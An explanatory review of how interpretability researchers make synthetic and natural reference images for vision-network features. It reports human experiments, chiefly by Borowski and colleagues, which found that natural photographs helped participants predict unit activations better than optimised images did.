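# Human evaluation of neural network feature explanations using reference examples

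## What does it mean to explain a feature with examples, and how can people test the explanation?

An artificial neural network that recognises objects in photographs contains many small computing elements, each of which responds more strongly to some images than to others. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these responses depend on. They often collect images that make one element respond strongly and show them to a person, who looks for what the images have in common. The images may be photographs from a dataset or pictures that a computer has optimised to produce a strong response. Researchers call the pattern an element responds to a feature, and they use the images to explain it.

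Since 2020, researchers have tested whether example images explain a feature by asking participants to study the images and then predict how the network will respond to new ones. Understanding these experiments requires some basic knowledge of how a network is structured.

### Units and activations

The network takes in a picture as pixel values and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes its numbers from those of the layer before. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, a review for vision scientists, describes an influential network from 2012 that takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and has seven hidden layers, with about 650,000 units in total, and 1,000 outputs, one for each category of object. Most of its early layers are convolutional, which means that they apply each small template of weights at every position of the picture. The results for one template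 form a grid with one number per position, called a channel or "feature map". Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly the network responds at that position. Experimenters usually average the grid to get a single number for the whole picture. The word "unit" can mean either one neuron, at one position of the grid, or the whole channel.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that did most to popularise optimised images as explanations, discusses channel 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of the network InceptionV1. The first optimised image for this unit contained eyes and downward curves, so a viewer could easily have concluded that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Further images, optimised to differ from one another, had no eyes, and one had upward curves. Fur texture now seemed a better guess. Photographs with a high activation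 broadly supported it, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

A viewer forms a hypothesis about a unit from a set of examples. In the spoon example, the first hypothesis was wrong even though the image behind it was genuine. Kriegeskorte argues more generally that no single image can characterise a unit deep in a network, so one has to consider many. Such a unit does not compare the picture with a fixed template; if it did, the network would not need its depth.

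Units at different depths in a network respond to different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports detectors of edges and curves in early layers and of floppy ears and wheels in later ones. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* adds units that respond to dogs on leashes and to one particular kind of animal snout.

### Units with several meanings

Some units respond to things that share no common pattern. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that cats and cars might share and concluded that there is none, since images optimised to activate the unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. A unit like this is called polysemantic. Someone who sees nine cats as examples for unit 55 will correctly learn that it responds to cats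 but will fail to predict that it also responds to cars.

The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for why such units exist. In the version given in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a layer with *d* dimensions encodes *m* features, where *m* is much larger than *d*, so the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and any one neuron takes part in many such combinations. Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has rigorously proved this, but it has influenced what researchers choose to explain, because if features are directions, single neurons may be the wrong things to collect examples for.

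A sparse autoencoder is the most common tool for finding better candidates. It is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary:

activations ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a direction, each α is the strength of that feature for the given input, and nearly all the α's are zero. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute a list of activations for each patch. For five of their six networks, the dictionary held 7,680 features, ten times the number of dimensions in the layer, and at most 38 could be active on any one patch. Each dictionary feature is meant to have one meaning, whereas a neuron has several. Sparse autoencoders do not always achieve this, and Barez and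 colleagues list several known faults, including dictionary entries that never become active and dictionaries that change when training starts from a different random seed. A dictionary feature can still be tested in the same way as a unit, because it has an activation for every image, so researchers can collect examples for it and ask people to interpret them.

### Why researchers wanted a test

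Reference examples are the images a person studies to understand a feature. Natural reference examples are the photographs in a dataset that activate the feature most (maximally activating examples) or least (minimally activating examples). Synthetic reference examples are images optimised by computer to maximise or minimise the feature's activation.

For years, the main evidence that such examples explain anything was that they looked convincing. Kriegeskorte pointed out in 2015 that the units in published figures, including his own, had been chosen because they fit a preference for interpretable units, and that units like them "may be the exception rather than the rule". *Feature Visualization* openly labels one of its displays as hand-picked for interpretability, but a reader who sees only the selected cases cannot tell how the rest of the network would look.

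Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue more generally that an evocative picture gives viewers a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it represents the network faithfully, and that inspecting pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not. They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random noise like the static on an untuned television. A method that computes the "optimal" input for this neuron may produce a plain grey square. The square correctly solves the optimisation problem, but it is a bad guide to the neuron because it looks nothing like the images that most strongly activate it.

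Their other case study concerns saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. These maps looked sensible too, but other researchers found that several of the methods produced nearly the same maps after they reset all the network's weights to random values. In one experiment, the maps did not improve people's predictions of the network's answers. Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as the starting point for understanding, but they ask for hypotheses that an experiment could refute and for numbers instead of impressions. For methods meant to inform people, they also want controlled experiments with people, which many studies had left out.

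Careful researchers arguably already had ways to prove their own explanations wrong. Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors of InceptionV1. They rotated photographs that activated one detector and found that its response faded as the response of the detector for the next orientation rose. They also set the weights of replacement detectors by hand, following their own account of how the detectors work, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. This is stronger evidence about a particular unit than any panel of participants could supply. But gathering it is slow, and their conclusions rest on thousands of hours with individual neurons. A test with people can settle whether a newcomer who sees only the pictures would reach the same understanding, which these methods leave open.

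*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up the criticism by Leavitt and Morcos. It finds that methods which intervene on a network's internals come closer to answering that criticism, but still too often lack a stable unit to intervene on and clear criteria for success or failure.

### Prediction as the test of understanding

Testing an explanation requires some behaviour that shows whether a person has understood it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that most evaluation relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed several tasks to replace it. The most relevant here is forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The correct answer is the model's actual output, even when the model is mistaken. Someone who understands a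 model can predict what it will do, so an explanation that provides this understanding should improve their predictions.

Another task on their list asks people to compare two explanations and pick the better one. This measures which explanation people find more convincing, which may not be the more accurate one. Forward simulation has the advantage that participants can fail the task even if they like the explanation.

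Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish experiments in which experts do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, from experiments in which lay people do a simplified task. Tests with reference examples are of the second kind, which is cheaper and easier to control but further from actual use. A good score is evidence that people can predict a unit's behavior, but it takes further argument to conclude that they can find faults in a network or compare two networks.

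### One trial, from the participant's side

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed a two-choice version of forward simulation in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). Most later work has adopted this version or reacted against it.

Suppose a unit responds to fur texture. The participant sees nine maximally activating reference examples on one side of the screen and nine minimally activating ones on the other, without the unit's name or layer. In the centre are two photographs not yet shown in this trial, the query images. One activates the unit strongly and the other hardly at all, and the participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly. The participant may notice that the first group is full of shaggy animals and the second of smooth, flat surfaces, and so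 choose the query image with a terrier over the one with a swimming pool. Under each query image are the numbers 1 to 3, and clicking one records both the choice and the participant's confidence in it. There is no time limit, but the computer logs the response time. A green frame then appears around the correct image, and the next trial begins with another unit.

Borowski and colleagues explained the task without technical terms to participants with no background in machine learning. They described the reference examples as the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked participants to spot another favorite. In occasional catch trials, the query image was a copy of one of the reference examples, so anyone paying attention would get it right.

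Except in such catch trials, the query images must be new, because participants could otherwise succeed by remembering the images they have already seen. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, criticises three earlier studies for using the same items both to explain a model and to test people's predictions of it.

The score is the proportion correct, the share of trials in which the participant picks the right image. Guessing gives 50%. That makes 50% the obvious point of comparison, but it is not quite the right one, because people may do better than chance for reasons unrelated to the examples. A photograph with a striking object in it might seem the likelier choice for any unit whatever, and the hunch might often be right. So Borowski and colleagues also ran trials with the two query images and no reference examples at all. The basic measure of benefit follows:

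benefit = accuracy with reference examples − accuracy without them

If participants were right in 85% of trials with examples and 55% without, the examples would have raised accuracy by 30 percentage points, not the 35 points between 85% and chance. Even 30 points may overstate how well the examples explain the feature, because participants can sometimes rule out a query image that resembles the minimally activating examples without any idea of what the feature is. Colin and colleagues later found that people scored above 50% even when the maximally activating examples gave almost no information.

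*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) applies the same logic but measures speed as well as accuracy. It divides the information people's answers carry about the model's answers, in bits, by their average response time in seconds. By this measure, an explanation is good to the extent that it raises the rate above what people achieve without one.

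### Features inside the network and final decisions

Schmidt and Biessmann asked people to sort books into nine categories and film reviews into positive and negative ones, and compared their answers with a model's. Like this study, nearly all user studies before 2020 tested whether people can predict a model's final decision. According to Borowski and colleagues, their study was the first to test whether people can predict activations in the middle of a network.

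A model's final decision comes with a label that people already understand, and a good model mostly gives the label that a sensible person would give. Someone who knows nothing about the model can therefore predict much of its output by answering the question correctly, so an explanation can only prove useful on the remaining cases, chiefly the model's mistakes. A unit in layer mixed4a has no label, and knowing what a dog is does not tell anyone that the unit will respond to a spoon. Participants have to learn about the unit mainly from the reference examples, which makes internal features a cleaner test of examples as explanations.

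A person who predicts a unit's activation perfectly may still have learned little about what the network will decide. Leavitt and Morcos describe a well-known unit in a language network whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative in tone. The unit was very easy to interpret, yet when other researchers removed it, the network could still detect tone almost as well.

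## How are synthetic and natural reference examples made?

Whether researchers compute reference examples or pick them from a dataset, they have to make decisions that affect what a participant can learn about a feature.

### Optimising an image for one unit

Researchers call the method for making synthetic examples activation maximisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscience, where researchers study a brain cell by looking for the stimuli that make it fire most. With an artificial network there is no need to guess which stimuli to try, because a computer can work out how to change an image so that a unit responds more. It looks for the image x* that solves

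x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For a minimally activating example, the computer searches instead for an image that produces a very low activation.

The search starts from random noise, and the network's weights stay fixed throughout. At each step the computer calculates the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how much a small increase in that value would raise the objective. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient:

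new x = x + η × gradient of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where η is a small step size. After a few thousand steps, an image has emerged from the noise. The target can also be a direction in a layer's activations, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder, as long as the computer can calculate a gradient for it.

Without a penalty or some other constraint, the method raises the activation but fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that look like noise. An input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 adjustable numbers, and most combinations of their values never occur in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* compares the results to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often invisibly, to make a network misjudge them. The paper says the patterns are not fully understood, but partly attributes them to layers that shrink the grid by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring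 ones. When the gradient is traced back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than others, in a checkerboard pattern.

### Remedies for the noise

The most direct way to remove the noise is to penalise fine detail, for example by making R(x) the total difference between neighbouring pixels, or by blurring the image a little at every step. But this also removes sharp edges, which many units respond to.

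Random transformations are more selective. Before each step, the computer shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts, so it maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions of the image. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, but a dog's ear remains recognisable. At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

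The third remedy changes how the computer stores the image. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad ones that make one side lighter than the other to very fine stripes, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of these waves. In photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy. The computer therefore optimises a list of wave coefficients z, multiplies them by fixed weights w that favour the broad waves, and converts the result back into pixels:

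x = F⁻¹(w · z)

A step of a given size now changes the coarse layout of the picture much more than its fine texture. The recipe treats colours similarly, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. In principle this changes only the path the search takes, not which image is best. The path still matters a great deal, because in practice the search never reaches the best image. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images.

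A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce. The results are the most photorealistic, but they have a serious drawback as explanations because a viewer cannot tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

### Nine different images

These remedies produce one good image, and a unit may respond to several patterns. To get a varied set, the computer optimises all nine images together and adds a diversity term to the objective. For each image it computes a table G, known as a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is

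G(i, j) = sum over positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

The table records which channels are active together, regardless of where in the image. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between two images' tables, summed over all pairs of images, so the objective improves when the images contain different combinations of patterns. For a unit in layer mixed5a that responds to balls, this produced several kinds of ball, whereas simple optimisation had produced one image.

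Pushing the images to differ from one another can introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. It also does not sort a feature into the categories a person would choose, such as footballs in one image and golf balls in another.

Borowski and colleagues used this method with its published settings. The synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. To make the two types more comparable, they tried stopping the optimisation once an image's activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. This method therefore produces recognisable content only at activations far higher than those produced by photographs.

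The research project Explainable Intelligent Systems raises a more general objection. Researchers adjust the method for generating the pictures and keep a change if it makes them easier to understand, so intelligible pictures are weak evidence that the network's units are intelligible. The project also doubts that the fine patterns are noise, because nobody has shown that networks don't use them on real photographs. The objection is convincing against anyone who treats the pictures themselves as findings about the network. It has less force against an experiment that tests whether the pictures help participants make better predictions about photographs, since the pictures have to pass that test however researchers chose the method.

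### Deeper networks

Researchers developed the recipe mainly on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and it works poorly on deeper and more recent networks. To find out why, Fel, Boissin and colleagues generated an image for each of the 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023). They compared the average frequency spectrum of these images with that of the photographs in ImageNet, the dataset used to train most of these networks. The synthetic images had far more energy in the fine waves. Fel and colleagues did not find this in older networks, and they suspect that in very deep ones the weights w no longer suppress the fine waves enough.

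Their method, MACO, replaces the weights with a fixed limit. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which says where its crests lie. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average over ImageNet and never changes them. The computer optimises only the phases φ:

φ* = argmax over φ of the average of a( τ( F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)) ) )

where r is the fixed set of magnitudes and the average runs over random transformations τ. An image made this way cannot contain more fine detail than an average photograph. The restriction costs little in recognisability, because people recognise objects mainly by phase, which determines where edges fall. MACO needs no penalty and no λ, only two kinds of transformation (random crops and added noise), and 256 steps. It also records which areas of the picture the gradient acted on most and makes the rest transparent, so that viewers do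 not puzzle over leftover background.

When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency, the crops and the noise, the class score that the images reached rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs of the class. A method therefore has to trade how typical an image is of the network's inputs against how close it comes to the true maximum score. Fel and colleagues also concede that realistic images need not be good explanations, and that a feature may depend on a pattern whose spectrum is unlike that of a photograph. In their test with people, though, participants did better with MACO images than with the older kind.

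Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, still find repetitive patterns in MACO images. When they made images for the output classes of a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, that same network assigned only 29% of the MACO images to the intended class. Their method matches the activation distributions of real images instead of maximising activation. For a unit inside the network, it collects the image patches that activate the unit most, records how activations are distributed in each channel of some earlier layers, and optimises a new image until its distributions match those of the patches. This discourages repeating a motif across the image, which would produce more high activations than real images do.

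Synthesizing images to match real ones brings back the incidental details that synthesis was supposed to avoid. If a unit responds to beaks and most birds in the collection stand on grass, the new image will contain grass. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit's response, so how well the image separates beak from grass depends on that estimate.

### The same procedure for several networks

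A comparison between networks needs synthetic images of similar quality for each, or the scores will reflect how the images were made as much as the network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks and found that no single number of steps or strength of the diversity term suited them all. In extreme cases, even two units in the same layer needed different values.

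They used natural images as the benchmark for synthetic ones. For each unit, they recorded the highest and lowest activations produced by any photograph in the dataset, and checked that synthetic images made without a diversity term went beyond that range. They then searched for the strongest diversity term whose images still activated the unit at least as much as every photograph. They started at a strength of 1 and multiplied it by ten until the images fell short. Then they ran six steps of binary search, each testing a value between the highest strength known to work and the lowest known to fail. If 10 worked and 100 did not, six halvings would narrow the gap from 90 to about 1.4.

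The paper gives two accounts of when the optimisation stopped. In the main text, it depended on the relative activation the images had reached. In the appendix, the optimisation ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the average size of the gradient was no longer falling. Either way, the search over diversity guaranteed a minimum activation for every unit but did not make activations equal across units, so some units may still have had much more extreme images than others.

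Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers among their nine networks, because the usual procedure gave incoherent pictures. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues had already obtained clear images from transformers in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022). They targeted a layer in which each patch has 3,072 activations instead of the usual 768, and at each step they randomly shifted the image, changed its colours and added noise. Zimmermann and colleagues thought the noise was so strong that the method amounted to a random search for activating images. With weaker noise, the pictures became unintelligible again. Synthesis for transformers has since become ordinary practice. In 2026, for example, Colin and colleagues used MACO for dictionary features from six transformers.

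### Choosing photographs

Natural examples need no optimisation, but taking the nine photographs with the highest activations and showing them to everyone would make the result depend on those nine. Borowski and colleagues wanted up to 20 participants to see different images that were equally informative. They ran all 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set through the network and ranked them by the channel's average activation. Each participant needed nine reference examples and one query image from each end of the ranking, so they took

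(9 + 1) × 20 = 200

photographs from the top and 200 from the bottom. They divided each group by rank into ten bins of 20 and gave every participant one photograph at random from each bin. Without the bins, one participant might have received the ten strongest photographs and another the ten weakest of the 200. The query images were to come from the most extreme bin, to make the right answer as clear as possible.

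A footnote in the paper describes a coding error found after the experiment. The program selected every tenth photograph instead of every twentieth, so the experiment used only 110 photographs from each end. As a result, different participants' sets overlapped, and the strongly activating query images came from ranks 91 to 110 instead of the top 20. The error probably matters little, because rank 110 is still within the top 0.25% and the trials with synthetic examples drew their query images from the same pool.

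Later experiments changed the order in which they took query images and reference examples from the ranking. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues ranked about 600,000 training photographs, used the top 20 as query images and took the reference examples from the ranks just below. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did the reverse, taking 180 candidate reference examples from the top and the query images from the ranks after them.

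A photograph does not show which part of it the unit responds to, so several researchers have added this information. One version of the 2021 experiment blurred everything except one important patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that marking the most active patch and naming the image's class made features considerably easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues show nine photographs, each with a heatmap, alongside one MACO image.

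### The case for each type before the tests

The main argument for synthetic images is that they can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it in photographs. The strongest photographs for a unit that responds to feathers will mostly show birds, with beaks, claws and blue sky, and a viewer cannot tell which of these features activates the unit. Likewise, photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face. An optimised image starts from noise, and the computer adds only what raises the activation, so in theory it should show the eye alone. *Feature Visualization* also cites the method's flexibility, since it can show what two units respond to jointly, or how an image would have to change to activate another unit as well.

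The same article also lists advantages of photographs. A dataset contains varied examples without needing a diversity term, and it includes examples with moderate activations as well as extreme ones. Photographs are easier to take in than synthetic images, which look strange, and people usually want to predict the effect of natural inputs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues add two doubts about the causal argument for synthetic images. The penalties and transformations that make an image legible may also change what it shows, and the maximum of a function generally does not describe the whole function. They tried a mixed set of five photographs and four synthetic images, hoping to combine the familiarity of photographs with the precision of synthetic images.

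Before the first experiment, the causal argument was more persuasive. Borowski and colleagues included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised by how well people did with them. But the causal argument makes little difference in the two-choice task. A participant who sees nine birds and wrongly concludes that the feather unit responds to birds will still usually choose correctly, because the photograph that activates the unit most will probably show a bird too. The mistake is likely to lead to a wrong choice only when feathers and birds appear in different query images.

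## Which helps people more: synthetic, natural or no examples?

Borowski and colleagues studied this question in two laboratory experiments on InceptionV1. Participants predicted a unit's response better with natural examples than with synthetic ones, and much better with either than with none. The size of the difference depended on how many examples they saw, which units they judged and where they did the task.

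### The first experiment

Ten people took part. All were familiar with convolutional networks, and most were familiar with this kind of synthetic image. None knew the purpose of the study. They sat in a darkened room, 60 cm from the screen, with their chin on a rest. Each judged 45 units in three conditions: with synthetic examples, natural examples or no examples. In the first two conditions, they saw nine maximally and nine minimally activating images.

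InceptionV1 contains nine blocks, called Inception modules, each with four parallel branches. Three branches apply templates of different sizes, and the fourth pools neighbouring values. Borowski and colleagues randomly chose one unit from every branch of every block, for a total of 36. They also hand-picked nine units from the pooling branches because the synthetic images for those units looked easy to interpret.

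Each unit appeared once in each condition, with different query images each time, so participants could not repeat an earlier answer. The session began and ended with trials without examples. In between, blocks of synthetic and natural trials alternated. Half the participants started with synthetic examples and half with natural ones, so practice did not favour either type.

Participants chose correctly in 92% (±2 percentage points) of trials with natural examples and 82% (±4) of trials with synthetic ones, where the margins are two standard errors of the participants' averages. Without examples, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Natural examples therefore raised accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points and synthetic ones by roughly 30. Participants made more than twice as many mistakes with synthetic examples (18 per hundred trials) as with natural ones (8 per hundred).

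The result without examples shows that hunches about striking query images hardly helped in this experiment, so nearly all the accuracy above 50% came from the examples.

On trials they got right, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images, and they chose the highest of the three confidence levels much more often. Haste cannot explain their lower accuracy with synthetic images, because they spent longer on those.

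Inattention cannot explain the results either, since participants missed only 2 of 180 catch trials. At the end of the session, the researchers repeated six trials from each condition. Participants mostly gave the same answers when they had examples and were less consistent when they had none, as one would expect if they were close to guessing without examples. But many remembered the repeated trials, so the consistency partly reflects memory.

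### Differences between units

Natural examples helped people more than synthetic ones in most layers and in all four branches. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to work best in the early layers, where units respond to simple patterns such as stripes and colours, but found no such trend. If anything, the first and last of the nine blocks were slightly harder than the rest with both types of example. One unit in the first block seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. This was surprisingly clear from the photographs and surprisingly unclear from the synthetic images, yet eight of ten participants were right with photographs and seven with synthetic images. The researchers suspect that the diversity term and the standard settings, which they had not tuned to each layer, made some of the early synthetic images worse than necessary.

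Units that everyone got right tended to involve recognisable parts of objects, such as dogs at one end of the range and people at the other, or a simple contrast of shape, such as round against angular. For one of the hardest units, only four of ten participants chose correctly with synthetic examples, but nine did with photographs. For another, four chose correctly with photographs and nine with synthetic images. In both cases, the images in the difficult condition were so varied that it was hard to see what they had in common. With only ten answers per unit and different query images in each condition, either result could be partly due to chance. But the second unit is a reason not to conclude from the averages that photographs explain every unit better.

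The correct query image sometimes resembled both the minimally and the maximally activating examples. For a unit that seemed to depend on eyes, one participant saw synthetic images with eyes and limb-like shapes among the minimally activating examples, and eyes and earthy colours among the maximally activating ones. The correct query image showed a frog. Eight of the ten participants still chose correctly for this unit with synthetic examples, and nine did with natural ones. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right image and could not tell how they had done it.

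The nine hand-picked units help test Kriegeskorte's worry that published units are unusually easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on them than on the random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for natural examples (p = 0.59) or for synthetic ones (p = 0.18). Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking makes little difference. But when they analysed both types of example together, the advantage of the hand-picked units was significant (p = 0.035). Nine units are also a small sample, and people were already right so often with natural examples that easier units could not raise accuracy much. The better evidence against Kriegeskorte's worry is that 36 of the 45 units were random and people could still predict most of them. This evidence covers only InceptionV1, which researchers often describe as unusually interpretable.

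### One example or nine, from one end or both

In interviews after the first experiment, some participants said comparing the maximally and minimally activating examples had been crucial. If they could see which query image belonged with the minimally activating group, the other had to be the answer. In a second experiment, Borowski and colleagues therefore showed participants either one or nine maximally activating examples, either alone or with the same number of minimally activating ones.

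The 23 participants were ten experts and thirteen lay people. Each completed 160 main trials, with 20 units for each combination of the four displays and two types of example. The experiment used 80 units, drawn at random from five of the nine blocks. This time there was no condition without examples.

With a single maximally activating example, participants were right in 73% of trials when it was a photograph and in 64% when it was synthetic (65% in the paper's abstract). Accuracy rose for both types when the researchers added either more examples or minimally activating ones, and photographs remained ahead in all four displays. With nine maximally and nine minimally activating examples, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images, so the gap between them grew from 9 to 19 points.

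Extra examples probably help more with photographs than with synthetic images because photographs differ in so many ways. One photograph of a bicycle doesn't show whether the unit responds to the wheels, the road or the rider. A second photograph, of a cart in a barn, rules out the road and the rider. Nine synthetic images come from one optimisation for one unit and may repeat much of the same content even with the diversity term, so each extra image adds less.

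This explanation is hard to reconcile with the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they isolate what causes the response. If they do, their advantage should be greatest when a person sees only one example, because a single photograph contains a lot that has nothing to do with the unit. Yet people did better with a single photograph than with a single synthetic image. Part of the reason may be that people can usually still choose correctly in the two-choice task when they mistake something that often appears with the feature for the feature itself.

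Publications sometimes present one optimised image as the explanation of a unit. This was the least helpful display in the experiment, and people who saw it performed only 14 points above chance.

### Experts and lay people

Experts and non-experts performed about equally well in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected experts to do better. Both groups did better with photographs. Among experts, more experience with synthetic images did not help consistently. Accuracy with synthetic examples fell with experience in the first experiment and rose with it in the second. Computational neuroscientists had no advantage either, although many of them know similar images from research on monkey and rodent brains.

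With ten people in one group and thirteen in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is plausible given the task. Participants did not know which layer a unit came from, so they could make little use of what they knew about networks. When asked about their strategies, they mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, the orientation of lines and small objects, all of which anyone can see. Several lay participants said that the feedback after each trial helped them find new strategies.

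This finding was perhaps as useful for later research as the main one. If lay people do as well as experts, researchers can recruit hundreds of participants online instead of bringing a few specialists into a laboratory.

### The online replication

In 2021, before moving their own work online, Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the result would hold there. They recruited 260 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave 130 of them natural examples and the other 130 synthetic ones. They chose these numbers to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Each worker judged nine units, one from the same branch of each block. The researchers excluded and replaced anyone who failed more than one of three catch trials, always chose the same side, or spent too little or too much time on the task.

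The workers were right in 84% of trials with photographs and 65% with synthetic images (both ±3 points). Each group of 13 workers saw the same trials as one laboratory participant, so the replication is strong evidence that the result does not depend on the ten laboratory participants or their quiet room. It provides no new evidence about other units or images.

The main comparisons so far are as follows:

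| Test | Participants | Units | Natural | Synthetic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine examples from each end | 10 | 45 | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| Second experiment, nine examples from each end | 23 | 80 | 91% | 72% | 19 |
| Second experiment, one maximally activating example | 23 | 80 | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| Online replication | 260 | 9 | 84% | 65% | 19 |

Between the first and second experiments, accuracy fell by ten points with synthetic images but only one point with photographs, although the display of synthetic images was the same. Lay participants did as well as experts, so their addition in the second experiment cannot explain the drop. The second experiment also left out the nine hand-picked units, but this can explain only part of it. Even if participants in the first experiment had always been right about those nine, they would still have scored 77.5% on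 the other 36.

Other differences may also have contributed. The second experiment covered only five blocks, including the first and the last, which had seemed harder. Participants also had 20 trials with each display instead of 45, so they had less time to get used to it. This may matter more for synthetic images, which look strange at first, than for photographs. The data cannot separate these explanations. The margins of error do not resolve the question either, because everyone in the first experiment judged the same 45 units. The margin of 4 points therefore reflects how much people differed, but not how much the score might change with another sample of units.

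With synthetic examples, the online workers answered faster and more confidently than the laboratory participants, but less accurately. Some laboratory participants had called the synthetic images exhausting to understand, and workers paid a fixed sum for a short task may not have made the same effort.

There is good evidence that photographs help people more than synthetic images do for this network and this task, but the four figures for synthetic images vary, and the best-known one, 82%, is the highest.

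### How the images seemed to participants

Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a slider from −100 to +100, how intuitively synthetic images explained photographs that strongly activated the same units. Participants gave these ratings for three units before the experiments and again after the second one. The researchers had chosen units with especially clear synthetic images, one each from an early, a middle and a late layer, so the ratings should have been favourable.

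The ratings were neutral on average and varied widely from person to person. After a full practice session, they improved significantly for only one of the three units. In the interviews, participants described some synthetic images as intuitive and said others matched no concept they could understand. Four participants had come to trust their first "gut feeling" about the images more than careful study.

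People can therefore make good use of images they do not find intuitive. This supports the decision to test predictions instead of asking for opinions, since ratings alone would not have shown how much the synthetic images helped. The comparison is indirect, though, because the three units participants rated did not appear in the main trials.

### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The query images were always photographs. Someone with natural reference examples could therefore compare photographs with photographs, whereas someone with synthetic examples had to work out how a strange, swirling pattern might look in a real scene. Borowski and colleagues say on the project's web page that the task comes down to judging which query image looks more like the maximally activating examples. If so, people might do better with natural examples because these resemble the query images, without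 learning more about the unit.

Borowski and colleagues raise this objection and give two answers. First, people who want to explain a network mostly want to know how it behaves on natural inputs, so the test should use them. Second, supporters of synthetic images had argued that these images show more precisely what a unit responds to because they are free from the limits of real photographs. In the experiments, this supposed precision did not help people predict responses to photographs.

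The first answer is convincing as practical advice. A researcher who wants to know which photographs will activate a unit should look at photographs, whatever the reason they work. Synthetic examples would probably help people more if the query images were also synthetic, but hardly anyone needs to predict how a network responds to such images.

This does not fully answer the theoretical question, because photographs may help in two ways that have little to do with understanding the unit. First, they share the lighting, textures and perspective of the query images. Second, they show what usually appears alongside a feature, so a participant can match that without noticing the feature itself, as with the feathers and the birds.

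There is some evidence that participants did not simply match categories. For a related experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the natural reference examples seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query image. They took their photographs from a larger pool, but their 18 units were all among the 45 in the first experiment. However, the label check could miss matches between broader categories, because ImageNet's labels are narrow. Participants could still match one dog with another, for example, even if the two breeds had different labels.

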